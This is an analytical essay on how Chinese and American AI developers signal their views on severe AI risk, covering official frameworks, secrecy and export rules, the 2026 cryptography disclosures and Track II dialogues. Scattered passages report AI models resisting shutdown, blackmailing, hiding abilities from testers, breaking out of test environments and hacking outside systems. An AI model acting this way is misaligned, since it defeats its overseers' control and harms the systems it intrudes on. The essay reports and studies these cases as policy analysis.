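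Several other organisations fill part of the gap. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, has translated many Chinese technology laws and regulations, and CSET concentrates on policy documents and standards. The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks, runs the fortnightly *China AI Bulletin*, which covers company releases, safety research, regulation, diplomacy and export controls. Chinese institutions also translate some of their own documents. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* included a bilingual text of version 2.0 of the framework, so English readers could easily read what it said about loss of control.

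These organisations' choice of subject may bias the picture more than their funding does. A newsletter about Chinese AI safety covers companies that act on safety, and has little to write about the many models released without any safety disclosure. The China Media Project looks for political control and finds many examples. An American who reads only one of them will probably think Chinese developers are more worried about severe risk, or more preoccupied with censorship, than they are.

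Informal writing by developers' own staff is the easiest to miss. The *China AI Bulletin* says it monitors government filings, standards, company releases and industry news, but doesn't mention personal blogs. Liu Shengyu's post about working at DeepSeek reached English readers within five days because it had spread widely in China and Zhang translated parts of it. The translation even kept an aside in which Liu, after naming communism as one possible future with AI, stops for fear of the censors. Similar posts by his colleagues that drew less attention in China would probably never have appeared in English.

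## How do politics at home shape what developers say about risk?

Liu Shengyu told his readers when he broke off a sentence for fear of the censors, but companies don't indicate where they have held back. Regulators, customers, investors and their own staff read their statements about risk before any foreigner does, and those audiences can make a company regret what it said.

### What a Chinese company gains or loses by speaking

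A company can't legally launch a chatbot in China until it has filed the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. The China Media Project reports that the company must guard against 31 kinds of risk and update its test questions at least once a month. One set of sample questions treats calls for human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Lee argues that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking such rules than about their models someday reaching a dangerous level of capability, because a political mistake can endanger their business now. This is plausible, but Lee infers it from the companies' incentives rather than from what their managers have said.

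The Chinese government also wants people to adopt AI quickly. Its "AI+" programme aims for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A company that publicly warned that agents might escape control would be arguing against a product the government wants almost everyone to use.

Companies can talk about safety more comfortably when it helps adoption. In its January 2026 report, CAICT wrote that unsolved safety problems seriously limited the technology's benefits, and that attention worldwide had shifted from broad risks to those that hold back industry. Its own published tests had shifted the same way. According to ChinAI, CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity in models. The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up.

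Some Chinese officials also dismiss American warnings. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the leading developers to slow down. Two days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). But he was answering an essay in which Amodei also treated Chinese progress as a threat. As Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling. The spokesman's quoted remarks don't deny that AI could escape human control.

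Extinction is not a forbidden subject either. Four days before the spokesman's remarks, a Chinese news site carried a *Global Times* report on Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. *AI Safety in China #24* describes an essay in which Zhou Hui, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, went further and argued that the central government should have legal power to suspend work on AI that threatened human survival.

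Prominent advisers reject the idea that China should slow down now. Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount," according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao sits on the national advisory committee on AI strategy and co-wrote the 2021 paper warning about AI that improves itself. He may have changed his mind, or he may think such AI is still far away. He also said that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy, so he could still be worried. Someone who heard only the Hong Kong remarks would probably not guess that he co-wrote the paper.

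A Chinese executive can say with little political risk that AI must stay under human control and that countries should cooperate. Warning about American models is also safe, since the minister of state security did so in September. An executive who called their own company's model dangerous, or wanted Chinese developers to slow down, would have much less official backing.

### The official line on loss of control

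The first version of a government-backed Chinese framework listed loss of control as a risk in September 2024. A state think tank gave that risk a fairly low priority in November 2025, and a new version of the framework listed it again ten months later. The new version therefore doesn't show that Beijing changed its mind.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how the wording of China's AI Safety Governance Framework changed. Version 1.0 did not rule out that future AI might compete with people for control. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle.

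CAICT published its ranking two months after that. As *AI Safety in China #24* explains, CAICT weighed the severity of a harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in some industries a medium priority because they were likely, though less severe. It ranked loss of control lower, despite its extreme severity, because it seemed unlikely in the near term and depended on immature technology. By that method, loss of control should become a higher priority as models improve, even if nobody at CAICT becomes more cautious.

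Soon afterwards, on 10 February 2026, CAICT added loss of control, deception and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. However, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these subjects.

The standards committee TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, the day of the "fear-mongering" remarks. In it, the committee no longer treats loss of control as only a future scenario. It describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It also calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself, in case the technology develops faster than people can foresee or control.

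The committee doesn't name the models. CAICT's January report had named some, including OpenAI's o3, which resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, and Claude Opus 4, which used blackmail in 84 percent of runs of one experiment. All the models it named for either behavior were American, which makes the subject easier to discuss in China. But Chinese models can misbehave in similar ways. The Straits Times reports that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

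The framework also calls innovation and development the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks. A company could follow it closely by finding Chinese suppliers and securing its data, while doing little about loss of control.

It isn't binding either. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, and says companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers. This gives companies a modest reason to show they are working on the dangers it lists.

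### Did companies follow?

| Date | Official step | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 describes AI competing with people for control | In December, 17 companies promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 makes preventing loss of control a principle | In October, Zhipu's chief executive signs the call for a ban on superintelligence |
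| February 2026 | CAICT adds loss of control and deception to its benchmark | In the same month, 13 companies sign commitments on the safety of AI agents |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 describes models that resist shutdown and deceive testers | Between October and early December, several companies disclose safety work on their flagship models |

The dates support the idea that companies speak after officials do, but less strongly than they seem to. CAICT drafted the 2024 commitments, and the industry alliance that released them also led the commitments on agents. Companies that signed were accepting official language, so their signatures are little evidence of their own views. Zhipu's chief executive went well beyond the official line, so he can't simply have been following it.

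Chinese companies didn't always have a single official position to follow, either. CAICT answers to the industry ministry, which promotes adoption, while the CAC supervises TC260's work on the framework. In July 2025, CAICT dropped the phrase "uncontrollable elements" from the company commitments, and two months later TC260 strengthened its warning about loss of control.

The long delay is also hard to explain. Officials named the danger in September 2024, but Chinese companies published hardly any safety results for another two years. If the companies needed only official permission, they already had it in 2024. By the autumn of 2026, Xi Jinping had publicly called for human control of AI, officials were planning a law, and an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face. Any of these events, or the new framework, could have prompted the disclosures.

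The framework makes Tang Jie's remark about self-improving AI weaker evidence of private fear than it first appeared to be. The subject seemed a bold choice for Zhipu's co-founder, but Tang probably raised it after TC260 had called for vigilance about the same thing, since Thorbecke described the remark on 1 December as recent.

### Less worried, or unrewarded?

Chinese companies may have said little about severe risk because they worry about it less than American companies do, or because they worry as much but gain nothing by speaking. Statements that echo the government don't show which explanation is right, because even an unworried company has reason to repeat what regulators want to hear. To find out, an outsider has to look at what companies do when the public isn't watching.

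If the companies worry less, we would expect them to do little testing beyond what regulators ask for and to have little to add in confidential settings. Their first disclosures would likely be thin, because they would have little earlier work to disclose. If they are worried but not rewarded for saying so, we would expect them to do more in private than they admit in public, to be franker with regulators or foreign researchers than with customers, and to be able to publish serious work soon after someone gives them a reason to.

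DeepSeek's record fits the second pattern better. Lee cites a report that the company tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. The report relied on an unnamed source, but a company that thought the risks were imaginary would have little reason to run such tests. Zhipu also fits, given what it told the Future of Life Institute about its tests and its policy of notifying a regulator.

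Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers are less worried. Tencent advertised that its models help improve themselves, although nothing forced it to raise the subject. Chinese managers also have a reasonable basis for being calmer, because their models lag behind American ones. Zhipu kept releasing flagship models after Zhang Peng, its chief executive, signed the superintelligence statement, which shows that the consequences of speaking out were bearable. Other chief executives could have noticed this, but they stayed silent.

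The autumn disclosures don't show whether the companies had been worried about risk but quiet, or had only recently started looking for it. Tencent published its long system card within about ten weeks of Framework 3.0, which suggests that some of the work already existed. But DeepSeek's outside assessment covered a model that was already three months old. The dates of each company's first published tests would help, since results from 2025 would suggest that it was already worried then, and results only from October 2026 would suggest that it had just started looking.

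A lack of reward for discussing risk probably explains Zhipu's and DeepSeek's silence better than secrecy rules do. There is too little evidence to say the same of Alibaba, MiniMax or most of the other developers, and secrecy rules may account for some of their silence.

The two explanations can also reinforce each other. If nobody rewards a company for looking for dangerous abilities, it will probably run fewer tests and find fewer alarming results. Its managers may then be sincerely unworried, but only because they had no incentive to find out. In that case, an American who asked them directly would get an honest answer but learn very little about how dangerous their models were.

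### What American companies risk by speaking

American developers face nearly the opposite problem. Some of their staff want them to sound more alarmed about AI risk, while the federal government wants them to keep developing AI.

The usual argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026).

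Bessent's argument depends on a belief about Chinese developers that is hard to check. Gao's speech in December supports that belief, but Gao was rejecting a slowdown that American executives had proposed alongside new limits on China. Nobody has found out how Chinese developers would respond if their American rivals slowed down.

President Trump went further than Bessent and called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". Yet his administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that often criticises Trump, says the administration has in effect created a secret licensing system. Developers also want the government as a customer. In 2025, the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI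 and xAI.

A company that depends on officials might play down a danger so that they don't block its next release, or describe the danger frankly so that they trust it with the release. To interpret either statement, a Chinese reader would need to know which officials the company was trying to please at the time.

The courts are a newer worry. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis each publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he called for a slowdown. The plaintiffs argue that the companies in this way made an illegal agreement to compete less, which would leave subscribers with worse products for their money. They want to represent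 subscribers across the country.

To win, they must show that a series of public statements amounted to an agreement. This may be difficult because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a formal pause. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to edit what executives say about slowing down.

Amodei had anticipated this problem in the essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety conversations between companies. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or a waiver, so executives can still make that request with less legal risk, although the president thinks it is part of a conspiracy.

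Employees push in the other direction. More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter that urged the government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. A company that competes for scarce researchers has a practical reason to express their fears in public, even if its executives don't share them.

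### Is American alarm sincere?

The test for interpreting Chinese developers' silence about risk also applies to American developers' alarm. If the alarm is sincere, we should expect people inside the companies to be at least as frightened in private as their leaders sound in public, and the companies to accept burdens they could have avoided. If it mainly serves the companies' interests, we should expect them to sound more alarmed in public than in private, keep their own plans unchanged, and leave the burdens to others.

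The best evidence about what people say in private comes from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this is "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives soften their language in the press to sound sensible. Someone who resigns out of fear may have spent his time with unusually frightened colleagues. But Coxon also accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so he had no obvious wish to flatter them.

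By the end of September, the call to slow down had also led to a lawsuit against the companies and scorn from the president. A company that wanted only to please Washington would have talked about beating China instead.

The companies' plans seem to reflect less alarm than their executives' statements. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the companies were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper arguing for a position, but it is right to compare the statements with the companies' plans. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause training in the summer after their models hacked outside systems, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards.

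*Global Times* concludes that the executives want to protect their dominance of the market. The American subscribers similarly complain that the companies' agreement serves the companies. A joint slowdown would spare them some of the cost of racing each other, and Amodei's chip controls would help keep Chinese rivals behind during the slowdown. However, the subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI "could kill us all" if private companies controlled its safety through agreements among themselves. He evidently thought the companies could be both right about the danger and self-interested.

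The fear of AI among staff at American developers looks real, and at least some of their executives seem to share it. The executives' commercial interest shows more clearly in the remedies they choose, since they want rivals to slow down as well and China to do without chips. A Chinese developer can reasonably believe their warning and still distrust their proposal.

The lawsuit may also make American companies harder to read. If their executives stop talking about a joint slowdown, it could be because they are less worried or because their lawyers told them to stop. Chinese observers would struggle to tell which was true of Anthropic, as Americans have long struggled to do with DeepSeek.

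## What does national-security secrecy withhold?

Laws or security agencies control who may learn some facts about dangerous models, including the results of tests for dangerous abilities, unpatched software flaws, government testers' reports and the abilities of unreleased models. A company can't decide on its own to disclose these facts, as it could if it were keeping quiet only to please a minister or avoid a lawsuit.

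Officials have a good reason to restrict evidence that a model is dangerous, because attackers can use it as instructions, as with the software flaws that Mythos found. As a result, a developer is often least free to share the evidence that would best explain its risk judgment to a rival.

### China's rules on secrets, flaws and travel

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers 科学技术中的秘密事项, or "secret matters in science and technology", if disclosing them could harm the country's security or interests. A fact becomes a state secret only when an authorised body designates it, so an alarming test result at Moonshot isn't automatically one. But the authorities only have to publish the detailed lists of what counts "within the relevant scope", so people outside it may never see them. A manager who isn't sure whether a result is secret will probably say nothing, and an American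 can't tell whether the manager is being cautious or following a formal order.

The rule on software flaws is much more precise. Since September 2021, companies have had to report a flaw in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. People who find a flaw in someone else's product generally can't publish it until a fix is available. They also can't share details of an unpublished flaw with 境外组织或者个人 ("overseas organisations or individuals"), except the company that provides the product.

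Suppose an unreleased Moonshot model found 50 unknown flaws in Google's browser during testing. Moonshot could tell Google, but it couldn't send the list to Anthropic to show why it was worried. It could probably mention the number, but Anthropic could easily dismiss that without the details.

Chinese companies have reason to stay on good terms with the ministry. In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division reported a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, to the American foundation behind it. According to Chinese media, the ministry then suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the division hadn't told the ministry promptly.

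Officials have also discouraged travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the Americans would detain them. Those who went anyway reportedly had to declare their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported a few weeks later that some DeepSeek employees had been told they couldn't travel abroad freely and had handed over their passports. These reports describe instructions rather than a published law, so outsiders don't know how many people the instructions cover or whether they still apply.

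Export controls may soon restrict what Chinese developers can share from within China. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not offering them to foreigners through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

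The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. An unpublished method of testing for dangerous abilities could still need a licence if it fell within one of the listed technologies, but it would be exempt once it had appeared in a paper.

### What the American government tests and doesn't publish

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. CAISI, then under its old name, published reports in late 2024 on its tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. According to a news report that Asia Society cites, administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order.

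The pause evidently didn't cover everything, or didn't last, because CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026, examines a Zhipu model. It reports that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser.

The report also contains scores for American models. On the full version of the browser test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2 percent of the available points and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent. CAISI ran the American models with some of their safeguards off, to measure the most they could do. Chinese developers therefore learn something useful about American capabilities, but only about models that Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced.

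The executive order of 2 June adds a secret threshold. National-security agencies, working with CAISI, are to use a classified benchmark to decide when a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before release. Asia Society explains that publishing the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about how America attacks and defends computer networks. A Chinese developer therefore can't find out how close its own model is to the American threshold, and couldn't adopt it even if it wanted to.

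OpenAI has been more open about its own threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced its Astra model had reached a "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get the strongest capabilities at first. Chinese readers could learn what OpenAI had concluded without seeing all the evidence.

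Tests of AI models for nuclear risks are even more secret. Since April 2024, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether the models could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic and the agency also developed filters that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that American companies founded. Rivals can therefore copy the safeguard without seeing the test results that led to it. A similar arrangement could work with Chinese developers if both governments allowed it.

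Secret reviews also make release decisions harder to interpret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If a review delays an OpenAI model, a Chinese observer might mistake the government's caution for the company's.

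China may have fewer secret test results than the United States, and some of what looks to Americans like Chinese secrecy may just be a lack of tests. According to Asia Society, Beijing has no clearly empowered body for evaluating frontier risks, and Chinese technical institutes don't appear to have built the links with security agencies that classified testing would require.

### What an American may tell Zhipu

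In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, saying the company's AI research had helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Anyone who wants to send Zhipu goods, software or technology covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which the department refuses by default.

"Technology" in these rules includes know-how, which people can export by talking. The rules count "oral or written exchanges with a foreign person" as one way of releasing it, even inside the United States. But they don't cover information already "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

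An OpenAI researcher having lunch with a Zhipu engineer in Singapore can explain OpenAI's published safety framework, argue about how likely loss of control is and say which danger worries her most. She would probably need a licence to give him unpublished code for testing whether a model resists shutdown, or to describe it in enough detail for Zhipu to rebuild it. She can listen to whatever he tells her, because the listing restricts only what goes to Zhipu. CAISI itself downloaded the weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers.

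Another exception covers some less sensitive technology that people release while working on technical standards. So the listing doesn't forbid even a fairly frank conversation about safety. But a wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison, and it isn't always obvious when someone has gone from explaining a worry to explaining a method, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against such conversations.

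The American rules and the Chinese draft both exempt what is already public, so developers are freest to tell each other things the other side could have read anyway. The exemption also lets them share safety methods that aren't dangerous in themselves by publishing them for everyone.

Export rules can also apply to finished products. In 2026, the Commerce Department barred "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards. The order temporarily took the model off the market, and while it was in force, Chinese developers could not lawfully use the model to learn about it.

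### The weaknesses that nobody would name

The events of December 2026 show how these restrictions work when a developer finds something serious. Those events involved cryptography, the mathematics used to keep messages private and prove who sent them.

Anthropic had already published findings on this subject in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them without putting the public in immediate danger.

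Meanwhile, according to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were privately telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. On 2 December, three federal bodies responsible for cybersecurity (ONCD, NSA and CISA) announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

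Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

American specialists outside the companies were confused as well. On 30 November, Anthropic had published theoretical attacks on lattice cryptography, which underlies some "post-quantum" methods, designed to resist quantum computers. Two days later, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, couldn't establish whether the government's warning referred to that research. The companies later said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported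 that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The experts seem to have been right, but a reader could easily have concluded that there was no new discovery.

A careful Chinese developer could work out quite a lot from the public statements:

| Public clue | Reasonable inference | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies found weaknesses separately | A strong enough model can find them, so a search is worth trying | The method and the computing power it took |
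| The weaknesses are mathematical and don't affect the American post-quantum standards | They probably lie in the older public-key methods that those standards replace | Which method, and how much weaker it is than people thought |
| NSA guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA, an older public-key method, as a stopgap | The NSA doesn't consider long RSA keys broken | Whether shorter keys are in danger |
| Both companies will finish switching their own systems by mid-2027 | They take the problem seriously | When they expect a practical attack |

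The first inference may be the most useful to a rival. A developer short of chips would be unlikely to spend a month of computing power on a search it thought had a 2 percent chance of success. It might well do so after learning that two competitors had succeeded. The companies couldn't have issued their warning without revealing that success.

The NSA's guidance is poor evidence of which cryptographic methods the models had weakened. Matishak and Martin report that the agency told operators of sensitive networks to remove several methods, including some used for websites, software signatures and cryptocurrencies. But the government had never approved those methods for such networks, and the guidance doesn't describe them as broken.

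The companies' timetable is better evidence. A June executive order requires the most important systems to move to the new methods for encryption keys by 2030 and gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the migration. Anthropic and OpenAI had also planned to take several years, but then chose to move faster. They probably would not have rushed such an expensive job if they thought the weaknesses had little practical importance. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, urged everyone else to speed up as well, and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's published research.

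It is much harder to tell how frightened the companies were. They said in their statement that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. VandeHei writes that the companies hadn't cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Both accounts can be true, but a Chinese developer who had read only the statement would probably have been less worried.

The joint statement also didn't mention a reported pause in the companies' cryptography research. Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google reportedly stopped its work in November. VandeHei thought it unclear whether all the companies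 had complied. A Chinese reader who relied on the statement, which argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, would probably have thought the work was continuing.

Outsiders can learn little about the companies' own risk judgments even from the pause, because the NSA asked for it. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. So to understand how America judged this danger, a Chinese developer would need to know what the NSA thought. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into other people's, so outsiders cannot tell whether it wanted time to fix the weaknesses, time to exploit them, or both.

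The silence might also leave Chinese users exposed. China's national standard for public-key cryptography, SM2, relies on elliptic curves, as do many Western methods. If the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, Chinese banks may have the same problem as American ones, and they have been told only to switch to newer methods.

### Withholding a discovery and stopping the search

The case for withholding the details is strong. Replacing a widely used encryption method takes organisations years, and naming the vulnerable method would tell attackers where to look long before defenders had finished replacing it. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a published attack could expose old messages as well as new ones. An American developer worried about these risks would likely keep quiet, but a rival could not tell from its silence whether it was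 worried or only wanted to protect its lead.

The case for pausing the research is weaker. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that companies should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully and give defenders time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If American researchers stop trying, they will find fewer weaknesses in time to repair them, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the blunter objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

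Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography. Still, the episode supports her. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, and the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public American ones by only about three months. A Chinese developer might well find the same weaknesses before the world has finished replacing the vulnerable methods.

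The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and build on it. A short pause would leave less to steal while the companies improved their security, which they say they have been doing. An open-ended pause is harder to defend because the chance that someone else makes the discovery independently grows every month.

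The NSA is now considering longer-lasting rules. According to Reuters, they could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, let the agency see significant findings first and limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them. The US government tried to control advanced encryption programs in the 1990s and largely failed.

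Requiring security clearances would probably do more than the pause to stop Chinese developers from learning what American ones fear. Clearances normally go only to American citizens, so many foreign researchers at these companies would lose access to the work, and their cleared colleagues couldn't discuss it with them or with anyone abroad. Asia Society had already warned that close cooperation between the leading developers and Washington could reinforce Beijing's view that these companies are part of the American national-security state. That view would be harder to dispute if the companies' researchers needed the NSA's permission to talk about a discovery.

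## Who meets whom, and what can the meetings convey?

People sometimes say in private what a lawyer or an official would have cut from a document. Most private discussion of AI risk between Americans and Chinese takes place in Track II dialogues, where nobody represents a government. (In Track 1.5 dialogues, some officials also attend in a private capacity.) In September 2026, Thorbecke counted about a dozen such exchanges since 2023. Very few of the known participants decide whether to release a frontier model.

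### Four series of unofficial talks

The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. They met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, and published a joint statement each time.

At the Beijing meeting, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none should help people build weapons of mass destruction. Most of the signatories were academics, but Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, note that a few came from companies. One was Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive.

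Zhang signed the Beijing statement six months before the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework listed loss of control as a risk. The Chinese government had already called for AI to stay under human control, but only in general terms. His signature is therefore better evidence of his own views than the one he added to the call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, after two versions of the framework had come out. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed the Beijing statement.

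In January 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had attended meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, organised by the Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and the participants published no statement.

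A Chinese developer's chief executive signed a statement that the leading American developers didn't sign, and American developers went to meetings that the big Chinese companies didn't attend. Neither case shows two rival developers comparing their worries. Some may have done so without announcing it, since organisers often keep attendance confidential.

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, which began in 2019, concentrates on national security. Besides its glossaries, it produced a principle that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings (2025), Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed this principle when they met in Lima in November 2024. But the principle concerns governments and their weapons, and it doesn't show how a company judges its own model. The people who speak for the dialogue in public are former officials and security scholars.

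The fourth series is broader. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) records its eighth round, held in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025 with the China-U.S. Green Fund as co-host. The participants discussed chips, mobile networks and trade as well as AI, and published joint recommendations with a list of each delegation's members.

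Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the eight-person American delegation. The other members were an insurance executive, two investors, two China specialists, the National Committee's president and a vice president of a technology trade association. Most of the Chinese delegates were professors or came from industry associations and the chip business. Neither delegation list includes anyone from a frontier developer.

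The delegates seem to have noticed the gap. They recommended that "leading labs and AI safety experts" hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, and that it be "not subject to bilateral pressures". They also wanted AI companies to join governments in future dialogues.

The same people also turn up repeatedly. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who drew the friendly lesson from OpenAI's escaped agent, was in the Chinese delegation in Beijing. In 2026 she also represented the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue in Geneva. An American who hears the same Chinese opinion at two dialogues and then reads it in an article may have got it from the same person each time.

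### What a conversation can add

Lantern, the invented Chinese developer, didn't mention biological weapons in its report. Suppose the American researcher who wondered about the company meets one of its managers at a dialogue in Singapore. She can ask whether Lantern tested for that danger and, if it did, what surprised the testers. A manager who has seen the results can usually answer in some detail, which would be hard to invent if the company had never run the tests.

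She starts with about a 34 percent chance that Lantern is unworried, 32 percent that it is worried but cautious, and 34 percent that it never tested. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an unworried manager would give a detailed answer half the time, a worried one 60 percent of the time, and one whose company hadn't tested only 5 percent of the time. If she gets a detailed answer, the probabilities become about 45, 51 and 4 percent. She can then nearly rule out the possibility that Lantern never tested, which she couldn't do from the report.

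The answer hardly helps her tell a worried manager from an unworried one. She could instead ask what test result would have stopped the release. A worried manager has probably thought about this, while an unworried one may not have.

Meetings also show what people bring up unprompted. A safety report covers what its readers expect, so a chapter on cyberattacks may be there only because regulators asked for it. If a Moonshot engineer keeps bringing up cyberattacks over dinner, he is probably worried about them.

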